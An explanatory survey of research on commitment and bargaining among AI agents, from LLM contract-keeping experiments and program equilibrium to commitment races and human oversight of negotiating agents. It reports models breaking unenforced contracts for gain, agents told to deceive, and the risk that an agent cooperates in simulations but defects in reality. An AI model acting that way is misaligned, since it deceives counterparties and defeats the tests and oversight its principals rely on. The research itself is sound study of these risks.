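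Much of the difference between repetition, mediation and contracts may disappear as models improve. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population whose users gradually switch to whichever models earn more. The agents that remained achieved at least 99% of the gain under each of the three devices, compared with 2% without any device. Repetition could therefore be enough among agents that play these games well, without an enforcer, as long as each side can still punish the other.

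Enforcement also does not protect an agent from a bad contract. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.85 on average, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes, while Qwen3-30B earned 1.78. Claude's earnings varied widely between runs, so its average is very uncertain. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, a weakness that opponents could exploit.

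### Agents that learn to bind themselves

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents from scratch by reinforcement learning rather than using LLMs, whose training data includes many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit. The software carries out the proposals if all agents commit; otherwise, each agent is free to act as it likes.

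In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents learned to propose cooperation, to commit to it when the other side also proposed it, and to defect whenever there was no joint commitment. They also learned to refuse deals in which they would cooperate while the other defected. Agents trained without any device ended up defecting. So did agents that could offer each other side payments, because they never found a contract that both would accept. The LLMs in *CoopEval* usually found one in a single attempt, which suggests that general knowledge and language make contracts much easier to use.

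In another game, one player has to make a sacrifice that the other can repay only later. In each round, a player can give up 1 point so that the other gains 2, but if both do this, or neither does, both get nothing. No deal about a single round can benefit both players. If they take turns, however, each gains 1 point every two rounds. Whoever gives first has to rely on the other to give next. The agents learned to take turns when Zhu and colleagues let them commit to several rounds at once.

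B's promise in the power-shift example has the same structure, since A would have to give up its chance to attack now in return for something later. The trained agents could make that kind of exchange because the software forced them to carry out the later part. Zhu and colleagues say explicitly that the environment serves as the commitment device.

### Contracts that agents write themselves

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests promises about later moves in a board game called CT-Bench. Two players try to cross a small board of red and blue squares, and must give up a chip of the matching color to enter each square. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones. A player who reaches the far corner gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and one who doesn't gets nothing. On some boards both players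 can cross without the other's help, on some neither can, and on the rest only the red player can.

The players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep these promises. On average, the six models failed to keep 32% of them. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Not all of these failures were deliberate, because a player could run out of the right chips.

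In other versions of the game, the players could first negotiate a contract with outside enforcement. One type, close to computer code, listed particular squares and who would pay for whom on each, and the software transferred the chips automatically. A player who could not pay got a score of zero. The other type was in ordinary language. The software saved the whole negotiation, and before each move a separate model judged whether the agreement covered that move.

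| Contract | Joint score as a share of the maximum, all boards | Games in which both players finished, boards where each needed the other |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 61% |
| Code-like | 89% | 79% |
| Ordinary language | 75% | 46% |

The judge made only 3 errors in 1,155 approved moves, so bad judging does not explain the poor results of ordinary-language contracts. Both types of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player on the boards where the players needed each other. Each player needed help with two squares, so they had to make further deals during the game. Players with code-like contracts proposed 3.0 such deals per game, compared with 1.4 for those with ordinary-language contracts. When players declined to trade, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time if it was in ordinary language and 74% of the time if it was code-like.

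Wyse and colleagues conclude that the agents relied too heavily on their ordinary-language agreements. Gaps may be easier to see in a list of squares than in a friendly conversation about helping each other, which can seem to cover everything. Although the enforcer worked almost perfectly, the agents did worse than with no contract because it could enforce only what they had agreed.

On boards where only the red player could cross alone, contracts mostly helped the blue player. Suppose the red player can earn 70 points by itself and the blue player needs one red chip. If the red player provides it, the red player finishes with 65 points and the blue player with 75. If the blue player then hands over 10 points, the red player ends up with 75 and the blue player with 65, and both gain from the deal.

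In a version that let agents transfer points, they could write such a contract, but both sides earned more than they could have alone on only 10% of the boards. With code-like contracts about squares, the figure was 6%. Those contracts raised the blue player's average score by 68% and did not significantly change the red player's. In about half of them, each side paid for the same number of squares, even though the red player needed no help. This resembles the equal split that leads to a fight when one side is much stronger. A red player that calculated carefully would often have refused.

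All of these results come from self-play among models that newer ones have replaced, so the failures in bargaining may be out of date. Most models also played each board only once per contract type. The advantage of code-like contracts over no contracts is harder to attribute to weak models alone, because enforcement removes the temptation to break an agreement, which a better player would notice more often.

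### What happens when nobody enforces the contract

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had three newer models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, negotiate contracts as customers and suppliers of a catering service. A contract ran for eleven weeks, with payments and deliveries in alternate weeks. Nobody enforced it, so either side could break it after signing.

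The models reached agreement in 98.1% of negotiations. To test whether they would keep their agreements, Sajja and colleagues gave them prepared contracts and paired them with a program that complied until the model broke the contract. The models broke it first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the final payment once the supplier had delivered everything. It earned about 6% more than a customer program that kept to the contract.

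After the last delivery, the supplier has no way to punish a customer that doesn't pay. By backward induction, the earlier exchanges could then fail too, as in the attack game with a known last round. The models broke contracts that were easy to fulfill about as often as they broke difficult ones.

Instructions helped more. Breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games when prompts forbade the agents to break the contract first or told them they would deal with the same partner again. But with both kinds of instruction, customers' earnings fell toward those of the program that kept to the contract, and suppliers' earnings fell well below them. A principal who cares only about profit therefore has a reason to leave such instructions out, and the other side cannot tell whether the prompt includes them unless the agents can inspect each other.

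Enforcement would have made some of these agreements worse for the parties. In one setting with highly unpredictable prices and losses, only three of the nine pairings of models negotiated contracts that benefited both sides on average. The agents never added clauses for supply shortages unless the prompts encouraged it, although such clauses could have made the deal more valuable. A court that stopped a supplier from breaching one of these contracts would have forced it to take a loss.

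*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) extends the comparison of commitment mechanisms to bank runs, debt rollover and crowdfunding, and examines why the mechanisms work better in some settings than in others.

### An enforcer that a rising power cannot defeat

In the two-period power-shift example, both sides would do better than in a war if B gave up all of today's stake and 0.6 of tomorrow's. A would get 1.6 instead of 1.5, and B 0.4 instead of 0.3. But A can't rely on B's promise, because by tomorrow B will need to give only 0.1.

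A contract like those in CT-Bench would solve this. A and B would sign it today, and the software would hand over 0.6 tomorrow, whatever B wanted by then. The contract is simpler than many that the agents in these experiments wrote, so current models could probably negotiate it.

But none of the enforcers in these experiments faces resistance. *CoopEval* deducts payments directly from the players' scores, and chips in CT-Bench are entries in a program that the players cannot alter. The agents trained by Zhu and colleagues cannot choose a different action once all have committed. A state that has grown stronger, by contrast, can refuse to hand over a province and fight anyone who tries to take it.

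How much A can count on getting tomorrow therefore depends on what the enforcer can do to a strong B. The table assumes that B gives up all of today's stake in every case.

| What the enforcer can do tomorrow | Most A can count on tomorrow | Total value of peace to A | Does A attack today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and B makes the offer | 0.1 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Propose a division, which B can reject and fight | 0.3 | 1.3 | Yes |
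| Fight for A, raising its chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.6 | No |
| Transfer the promised 0.6, whatever B does | 0.6 | 1.6 | No |

A mediator cannot prevent the war in the power-shift game if B can abandon the mediator tomorrow. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator can deter a player from acting without it because that player would get 1 instead of 2. In the power-shift game, B's worst outcome tomorrow is a war, which will be worth 0.7 to B by then. No mediator can persuade B to accept less than that, so A can get at most 0.3. To prevent the war, B would have to hand over its decision to the mediator today and be unable to take it back.

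A powerful ally for A could prevent the war. B should welcome one, since it would get 0.4 in peace instead of the 0.3 it expects from being attacked. But A has to believe that the ally will still be willing to fight tomorrow, when fighting will be costly and A will be too weak to insist on help. The ally's promise is another promise that no one can enforce. An ally strong enough to restrain B might also be able to take the stake for itself.

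B could instead leave a deposit with a third party that it would forfeit if it broke its promise. Breaking a promise of 0.6 gains B 0.5, so the deposit would have to be worth at least that much to B. It would have to come from outside the dispute, because B is already giving up all of today's stake. The third party would also have to keep it out of B's reach. Two firms can often arrange this through a bank and a court. Rival states may find it harder to agree on a third party that the stronger side could not pressure later.

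Repetition can't replace the enforcer here, even among agents that play well. It works in *CoopEval* because a player who defects in one round can be punished in the next. After a power shift, A can no longer punish B.

Some boards in CT-Bench come close to this situation. If both squares next to the goal have the same color, one player controls the other's last steps and may no longer need any help itself. Without a contract, controlling players broke 30% of their promises at these squares. A contract that could reward them with points when their partner finished reduced this modestly, to 21%. The contract gave the controlling player a reason to help but did not force it to pay for the squares.

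No experiment described here lets an agent overpower the enforcer. An experimenter could add this to the power-shift game by letting B cancel the contract tomorrow and take a penalty. To prevent an attack, B has to promise A slightly more than half of tomorrow's stake. B would gain about 0.4 by canceling that promise and giving A only 0.1, so B should keep its word only if the penalty is at least that large. A should therefore accept the contract when the penalty is 0.5 and attack when it is 0.1. An agent that accepted both contracts would be trusting B's promise without checking whether the penalty was large enough to make B keep it.

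## Commitment without an enforcer: agents that can inspect each other

An outside enforcer can't help A if B will be strong enough tomorrow to defy it. But if B is software, A might be able to check B's promise for itself by reading the program that will act for B tomorrow, provided nobody can change that program before then. People and governments can't be inspected this way, so AI agents may differ here from the leaders in Fearon's theory.

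### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows that such inspection can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player submits a program, which can read the other player's program before choosing an action. The payoffs are the same as earlier, with 2 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 3 for a lone defector. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the two programs form a program equilibrium.

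Unlike someone breaking an ordinary promise, a player who plans to defect here must submit a different program, and the opponent's program reacts to it before any harm is done.

Tennenholtz proves a similar result for games in general. Programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. Mutual defection also meets this condition, so readable code makes cooperation possible but not certain. If B's program always defects, A can do no better than defect.

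The model also assumes that the submitted programs determine what happens. Something must ensure that the program a player shows is the one that acts, even though no judge punishes anyone.

### Repairing a brittle agreement

If two firms wrote their agents separately, and each agent cooperated only with exact copies of itself, the agents would almost never cooperate. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one of two identical programs is enough to make them defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change how the code runs.

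*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as FairBot's proof system proves only true statements. But two FairBots seem stuck, since each must prove that the other will cooperate before it will cooperate itself.

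Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that they are not. The theorem concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules of proof. It says that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If a proof of P exists, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this from the code of the two programs, without first proving P. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

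A real program cannot search forever, but *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that two FairBots with a limited search still cooperate if the limit is high enough. It adds that Duclaux and colleagues have checked this kind of cooperation by machine.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it earns 2 points when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators. To avoid being exploited this way, an agent that shows its code has to show that its cooperation is conditional.

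Proving what an opponent will do is difficult or impossible when the opponent is a large neural network. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that only needs to run its opponent. With a small probability it cooperates outright, and otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's choice. When two such programs play, each simulates the other, and the simulations continue inside one another until one simulated copy cooperates outright and every program above it copies that choice. If that probability is 5%, the chain is 20 programs long on average. An opponent that always defects gets 3 points 5% of the time and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1.1, compared with the 2 it would get by cooperating.

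With three players, each program has to simulate two others. If each has a 5% chance of stopping without simulating the others, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the process may never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which makes them stop at the same depth. The paper proves that simulation can then sustain almost all the outcomes in Tennenholtz's theorem, but that it sustains fewer without shared random numbers.

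Agents do not all need the same method to cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a program of Oesterheld's type can cooperate with a proof-based one. In practice, though, the leading programs in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code because analyzing it was so unreliable, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026).

### Revealing a secret only to a safe listener

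Agents' ability to inspect each other can also help with private information, when proving one's strength would reveal something the other side could exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which country 2 is either strong or weak and has a vulnerable point in one of two places. Inspectors from country 1 who confirmed country 2's strength would also discover the vulnerable point. Suppose country 1 would gain 0.1 from a surprise attack there and lose 0.15 from an attack on the wrong place. Guessing loses 0.025 on average, so country 1 would launch a surprise attack only if it knew the location. A strong country 2 may therefore refuse inspection, and if country 1 thinks country 2 is probably weak, they go to war.

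The proposed remedy is a program that discloses information conditionally. Country 2's program admits the inspectors only if country 1's program will respond to their findings by offering the agreed division and not exploiting the vulnerable point. Country 1's program makes that offer only to an opponent that discloses. A side that submits a different program learns nothing and faces the harshest available response.

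DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can sustain any deal that leaves each side at least as well off as that response would, including all those that waste nothing. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, because it applies to parties who can lie about what they know, and here anything a party discloses must be true.

Each side wants to disclose only if the other will cooperate, which could create another endless loop. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this as Oesterheld does, by giving each program a small chance of disclosing and cooperating unconditionally. A cheat can exploit this, but if the chance is 1% and the highest possible payoff is 1, the cheat gains at most about 0.02.

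The theorem assumes that each side can prove its private information, read the other's program and be sure that the program it reads is the one that will act. Both sides must start with the same beliefs about what kinds of opponent are likely, submit their programs simultaneously and share a source of random numbers. They must also aim for the same deal, though the programs could sustain many. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that the human institutions and AI systems of the time lacked the transparency and powers of commitment this requires.

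Another difficulty is that an agent's code may contain the secret itself. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each agent could place a copy of itself in a sealed computing environment. The copies would read each other completely but report only what their programs decided to do and disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the environment would delete its contents.

Schlegel and Sun propose in *Conditional Recall* (2025) that agents commit to forgetting. An LLM can examine a secret in one session, report a decision, and lose everything else when the session ends, which a human negotiator cannot do. To make the forgetting credible, they would run the agent in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer where even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs. The environment can also prove to outsiders which program it is running. They report that this protection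 slows some recent AI chips by no more than about 7%.

In their military example, countries A and B each send a general to inspect the other's weapons. The generals negotiate based on what they saw and then forget it, so neither country can use the other's tactics in a later attack. The agreement would still reveal some information, because if B's general returns with an unusually bad deal, B can infer that A is strong, though not where A's weapons are.

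An agent that can forget what it learned doesn't need to promise not to exploit it, but forgetting doesn't prevent a shift in power. If B is gaining power over A, it will still be stronger tomorrow even if it forgets everything it learned about A. Schlegel and Sun attribute war to incomplete information or to leaders whose interests differ from those of the people who fight, and leave out the commitment problem.

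### What LLMs do with each other's code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether LLMs can read strategic code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when they removed comments and names that hinted at the strategy, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Models made more mistakes about programs that act partly at random. Newer models would probably do better, but the question was also easy, since the opponent never varied its behavior.

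Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs for two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game on a grid. Over ten stages, each agent saw its opponent's last program and wrote a new one that could read the opponent's current code. Some agents had instructions to maximize their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when deception helped them.

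The cooperative agents lost only a moderate number of points to the other two types. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which the more successful types spread, the plain score-maximizers took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative population and a deceptive one were both stable.

These results are weaker evidence about program equilibrium than they seem. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents moved to simple rules such as tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Each program played ten rounds, so it could punish a defection within the game, and repetition can sustain cooperation without inspection. A single round with a binding program would test inspection better, especially if compared with a version that hid the code.

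Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini read one agent's program and write the best reply to it, then switch sides and repeat. The agents quickly found the best outcome in three simple games. In a harder task, where two agents had to collect food together, performance rose and fell, and Lin and colleagues kept the best pair of programs found.

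In all of these games both agents wanted the same outcome, so neither had a promise to break. The finished programs also didn't read each other, because the LLM did the reading beforehand. In a single prisoner's dilemma this method should produce defection, since defecting is the best reply to a program that can't react to yours.

For short programs, a proof can replace an LLM's judgment. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs of how every pair in a library of eight programs would play. People wrote some of the proofs, and an AI agent built on Claude models wrote the others. An agent whose promises depended on a program of that size could give its opponent a proof that it would keep them.

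### What the rising side would have to show

In the two-period example, where A's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.2, both sides prefer peace if B hands over all of today's stake and between 0.5 and 0.7 of tomorrow's. Suppose A's program attacks unless B's program hands over all of today's stake and 0.6 of tomorrow's. Each side then does best by keeping to that division, so peace is a program equilibrium, even though war seemed unavoidable without an enforcer.

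The prisoner's dilemma is easier because the programs act as soon as they have read each other. In the power-shift game, a day passes between A's inspection and B's payment, and B grows stronger during that day. Before A gives up its chance to attack, B's agent must therefore show what its program will do tomorrow, including in situations that B could deliberately create. It must also show that this program alone will control tomorrow's stake.

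Both facts must stay true after the shift. By then B wins 80% of fights and A can no longer punish it, so the protection has to come from the system's design. B's larger army may make little difference if the stake is money that only the program can release. But if the stake is a province, B's soldiers can occupy it whatever the program outputs, unless the program also controls them.

A does not need to be certain that the program will still be in control tomorrow. If A thinks it will be with probability k, and B would otherwise hand over only 0.1, a larger promise can make up for some doubt.

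| Share of tomorrow's stake B promises | What B gains by escaping the promise | How likely A must think it that the program stays in control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | more than 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | more than 57% |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | more than 44% |

The middle column limits this remedy. A larger promise may also lower k, because it gives B more to gain by getting around its own program.

A also has to read the program correctly. Suppose A judges both honest and dishonest programs correctly 88% of the time, the accuracy o4-mini had on the easier test. If B promises 0.6, A should trust a program it reads as honest only if more than about 35% of the programs it might face are honest. If fewer are, too many of the programs A reads as honest will be dishonest.

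An agent could also bind itself by changing its own goals. If B's agent came to value keeping this promise above anything it could gain by breaking it, the agent would not be tempted to break it later, or want to change its goals back. A would still need evidence that the change was real. B's principal would still have its old goals, so it would also have to give up the power to replace the agent.

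### Is the code on display the code that runs?

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge an obstacle to their proposal, which is that B could show A one program and run another. Trusted execution environments partly solve this because they can prove which program is running. Schlegel and Sun list several known attacks on them, such as inferring secrets from the timing of a chip's memory. A also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, a third party, although the arrangement was supposed to work without one.

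Such a proof covers only what happens inside the protected environment. If the program is set to pay A tomorrow and B controls its clock, B can leave the program unaltered and still never pay. The program also needs reliable information about the world and control over the stake. Both conditions are easier to meet when the stake is digital money than when it is territory.

LLMs pose a different problem, because A cannot tell what an LLM will do by reading its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Lin and colleagues point out that two networks can behave alike even if their weights are completely different. A network that took another's weights as input would also have to be larger than an ordinary one, and its opponent would have to be larger still to read it.

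One reply is to have the LLM negotiate while a short, readable program controls the payment, so that A would need to check only the program. This suits a simple promise, such as handing over 0.6 tomorrow, but not one that takes judgment, such as treating A fairly.

Otherwise A could test a copy of B's agent, as in Oesterheld's method. If the copy kept its promise in all of 100 independent simulations of tomorrow, A could be about 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 3%. But that bound doesn't apply to the agent's real behavior if the agent can tell a simulation from reality. DiGiovanni and Clifton hide from their programs how deep in the chain of simulations they are, because a program that knew could cooperate in simulations and defect in reality. Hiding this from an LLM would be harder, since B controls what the real situation looks like and can include a signal that A's simulations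 lack.

### Threats and commitment races

A device that makes promises credible also makes threats credible. In the one-period dispute with even odds and war costs of 0.1 each, each side prefers any share above 0.4 to war. If A can bind itself to fight unless it gets 0.59, B's best reply is to accept 0.41. B would like to make the same threat to A. If both bind themselves this way before either can see the other's commitment, they fight, and each expects only 0.4.

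*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this danger for agents that choose only by expected consequences and do not care whether someone created their present options out of malice. Such agents give in to whoever has already committed, so each wants to commit as early as possible, even before it understands the situation.

Suppose each side either locks in a demand or stays flexible. Two flexible sides split the stake equally, and a flexible side gives in to a locked one. If neither can see the other's choice, one equilibrium is for both to choose at random, with the same probability of locking in.

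| Demand a side can lock in | Chance that each side locks it in | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.57 | 70% | 49% |
| 0.59 | 90% | 81% |

Extreme demands are the most dangerous because a side that stays flexible when its opponent locks one in gets little more than it would from war, so it has little to lose by locking in an extreme demand too. In this game both sides know the costs of war and power doesn't shift, so neither of Fearon's causes would lead to war without the locked-in demands. The same danger exists in the power-shift example, because A could bind itself to demand 0.69 of tomorrow's stake while B binds itself to give no more than 0.51.

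Faster inspection would let the slower side see a commitment in time to yield, but it would also reward speed. A side could instead refuse to yield to anyone who commits early. This removes the reason to commit early, but only if the other side learns of the policy before it commits. A compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding would give both sides time to notice a clash, though someone would have to impose it.

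*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid outside influence by not simulating its rival until after making its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining, more modest claim is that the proposed solution could keep a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster.

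DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, treats the race to commit as central to AI bargaining. It divides an encounter into two phases. In the first, each agent decides which commitments to make, when to make them, and what to learn about the other's commitments. The second begins once each agent knows the single program the other has committed to. The agents then make their demands, and if these are incompatible, each takes its outside option, which may be war.

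An agent in this model can commit in steps, for instance by handing later decisions to a successor. It can also stop itself from learning about the other agent's commitments. Agent A might do this while it is still working on a better program, to show agent B that an early demand would not influence it. The danger is that B does the same, and each commits without knowing what the other has committed to.

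DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents commit simultaneously, can read each other's source code or reach an equilibrium. Because they may not reach one, the percentages in the table above are only a benchmark, and overconfident agents could fight more often. But the model does assume that every commitment is fully credible and that no agent has private information. It therefore describes what could go wrong once B's promise is believable.

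### Keeping the bargain but not the war

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The Center on Long-Term Risk has a research agenda on such changes, partly because it thinks AI systems might lock in incompatible demands. In its example, two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done.

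The simplest such change is to replace real war with a simulated one. The agents make the same demands as before, but if the demands clash, they accept the result of a simulation. Neither has to concede anything or agree on what is fair. In the race over 0.59, a simulation with even odds is worth 0.5 to each side, while a war is worth only 0.4. If both still lock in their demands 90% of the time, the average payoff rises from about 0.42 to 0.50.

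A surrogate goal protects against threats. An agent designs its successor to care about some new, harmless thing slightly more than about what the agent really values. Someone who wants to extort the successor should then threaten the harmless thing. If the successor concedes exactly as often as before, the extorter loses nothing, and carrying out the threat does no real damage.

Making conflict safer can encourage agents to demand more. Once a clash does no damage, locking in 0.59 is always better than staying flexible. That is harmless against an opponent that also accepts simulations, but an agent that carried the habit into other disputes would start real wars. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore considers requiring an agent to make the same demands it would have made if its opponent had refused to take part. To check this, the opponent must verify what the agent would have done in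 a situation that never arose, which is harder than verifying what it will do.

The agents could also disagree about which improvement to adopt, and early commitments could rule out every such improvement. For example, a developer that prohibits its AI from changing its goals also prohibits surrogate goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test current models for such mistakes, and has so far found that the models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

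### Would AIs accept the result of a simulated war?

In an online forum debate about superintelligent AI, one participant suggested that two AIs on the verge of war could agree on a way to predict the war's outcome, such as a simulation or a war confined to 1% of the universe, and bind themselves to accept the result. Both AIs would seem to gain from such an agreement.

Another participant, drawing on Fearon, doubted that private information would be so easy to overcome. A simulation needs accurate facts about each side's strength, and an information gap serious enough to cause a war might also keep the sides from agreeing to share those facts. This participant was also unsure whether superintelligence brings the ability to make commitments. An AI might not be a single actor either, and the part that chose war could leave other parts to bear the losses. The first participant conceded that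 bargaining is tricky and that formal models may not settle the matter, since the AIs might not see themselves as playing the same game.

How strong the objection about information is depends on what a side loses by revealing it. A simulation is worth 0.7 to a strong A that wins 70% of the time, and a war is worth only 0.6, so A should agree to the simulation if it can prove its strength safely. A weak A might prefer to refuse and bluff, but if strong sides always agree, refusing reveals that A is weak. The objection is much stronger when the proof exposes a vulnerable point or a secret plan. Conditional disclosure and forgetting are meant to handle that case.

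Getting the loser to obey is harder because, as with Powell's coin toss, the side that loses the simulation may still do better by fighting. Schlegel and Sun mention an ancient precedent, the Battle of the 300 Champions, in which two Greek states each sent 300 men to fight in place of their armies. According to Herodotus, both sides claimed victory, and the full armies then fought.

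## What delegating negotiation to AI changes for firms and states

The two states in the Battle of the 300 Champions kept the power to fight on if they disliked the result. A firm or government that lets an LLM agent negotiate for it also has to decide how much power to keep. Keeping final approval is usually prudent because agents make mistakes, but giving it up can be an advantage in bargaining.

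### Fixed instructions as a commitment

The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this advantage with a house sale in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). A buyer values the house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. If the buyer simply claims that $16,000 is the limit, the seller has little reason to believe it, since the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. Suppose instead that the buyer is a company whose board has authorized its agent to pay at most $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. A seller who knows this can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

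Giving an AI agent fixed instructions helps a buyer only if the buyer cannot change them in time to affect the deal, and the seller can see both the instructions and the fact that they are fixed. If the seller cannot see both, the buyer loses flexibility and gains nothing in return.

*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) examines the second requirement with a small game. A proposer can keep $5 and offer the responder $1, or keep $1 and offer $5. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. The proposer will offer $1, because a responder who cares only about money will take it. But the responder could hire an agent and pay it only for refusing $1 or accepting $5. A proposer who can read that contract will offer $5.

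If the contract is secret, the responder can claim to have signed it without doing so. Katz proved in 1991 that a game with secret contracts has the same equilibrium outcomes as the game without an agent. Koçkesen and Ok qualify this result for cases where the proposer can see that the responder has hired an agent, but not on what terms. The proposer may then guess that the terms are tough, because hiring costs money and nobody would pay for an agent to accept the $1 they could have accepted themselves.

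That inference is much weaker for LLM agents. In the model, the only reason to use an agent is to have it bargain differently from its principal. But a firm may use an LLM agent just to save staff time, so the other side learns little about the agent's instructions from the fact that the firm uses one.

### Principals who can change their minds

Koçkesen and Ok also assume that principal and agent can't renegotiate once the game has begun. If they could, the responder would tell its agent to accept $1 after all, since $1 is better than nothing. A proposer who expected this would offer $1, even after reading the contract.

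In the house sale, a little doubt is enough to undo a commitment. Suppose the seller would accept as little as $15,000. Accepting $16,000 gives the seller a profit of $1,000. If the seller refuses, the buyer may overrule its agent and pay $19,000, giving the seller a profit of $4,000, or walk away. The seller should refuse if it thinks the chance of an override is above 25%.

A principal can easily override an LLM agent by rewriting the prompt, retraining the model, switching to another one or sending a person to continue the talks. This may take only seconds, whereas Schelling's board needed months. The seller therefore learns little about tomorrow's prompt from seeing today's. In the power-shift example, A can't rely on a promise from B's agent if B can replace the agent overnight, even if A has read the agent's program.

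A principal could ask a third party to lock the instructions, but Schelling saw a weakness in such arrangements. In another version of the house sale, the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if it pays more than $16,000. The seller can then offer that person a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell for $16,000 if the person refuses, which would leave the person with nothing. A company that hosted locked AI agents could face the same pressure. Schelling's answer was an institution whose success depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. A host with thousands of clients would have such a reputation to protect, and so a reason to refuse any single request.

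The instructions must also bind the agent. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that typically sold for $1,000, but whose agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900. A model may fail to follow a spending limit in its prompt. Putting the limit in the payment software makes it a better commitment, because the agent can't exceed it however the conversation goes.

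Locking the instructions is risky because the principal doesn't know exactly what the other side will accept. Suppose ordinary bargaining would gain the house buyer $2,500 on average, while a locked offer of $16,000 would gain $4,000 if the seller accepts and nothing otherwise. Locking the offer is better on average only if the seller is more than 62.5% likely to accept. Schelling warned that a fixed position can go beyond what the other side is able to concede, causing talks to break down. The risk is greater if both sides send locked agents.

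### Firms and the deals that courts enforce

Courts can usually enforce contracts between firms, so the commitment problem matters less to firms than to states. It can remain when a breach is too small to be worth a lawsuit, but firms that trade regularly risk losing future business if they break a contract.

Enforcement also makes an agent's mistakes binding. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) says that the company, not the software, is responsible when an AI tool makes an error. For agents built on weaker models, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* recommends software that checks whether a contract is profitable before the agent can accept it. This check would stop the loss-making deals that those models accepted, though it wouldn't make the agent a better bargainer.

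Companies have given AI different amounts of authority in negotiations. Revilla and Saenz report that Walmart uses it to negotiate replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items within preset limits, without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement. Regulation can also push firms toward human oversight, which European rules require for some sensitive automated decisions. Such oversight protects the principal from a bad deal but makes the agent's final offer less credible. A supplier who knows that a human buyer can approve an exception has a reason to hold out for one.

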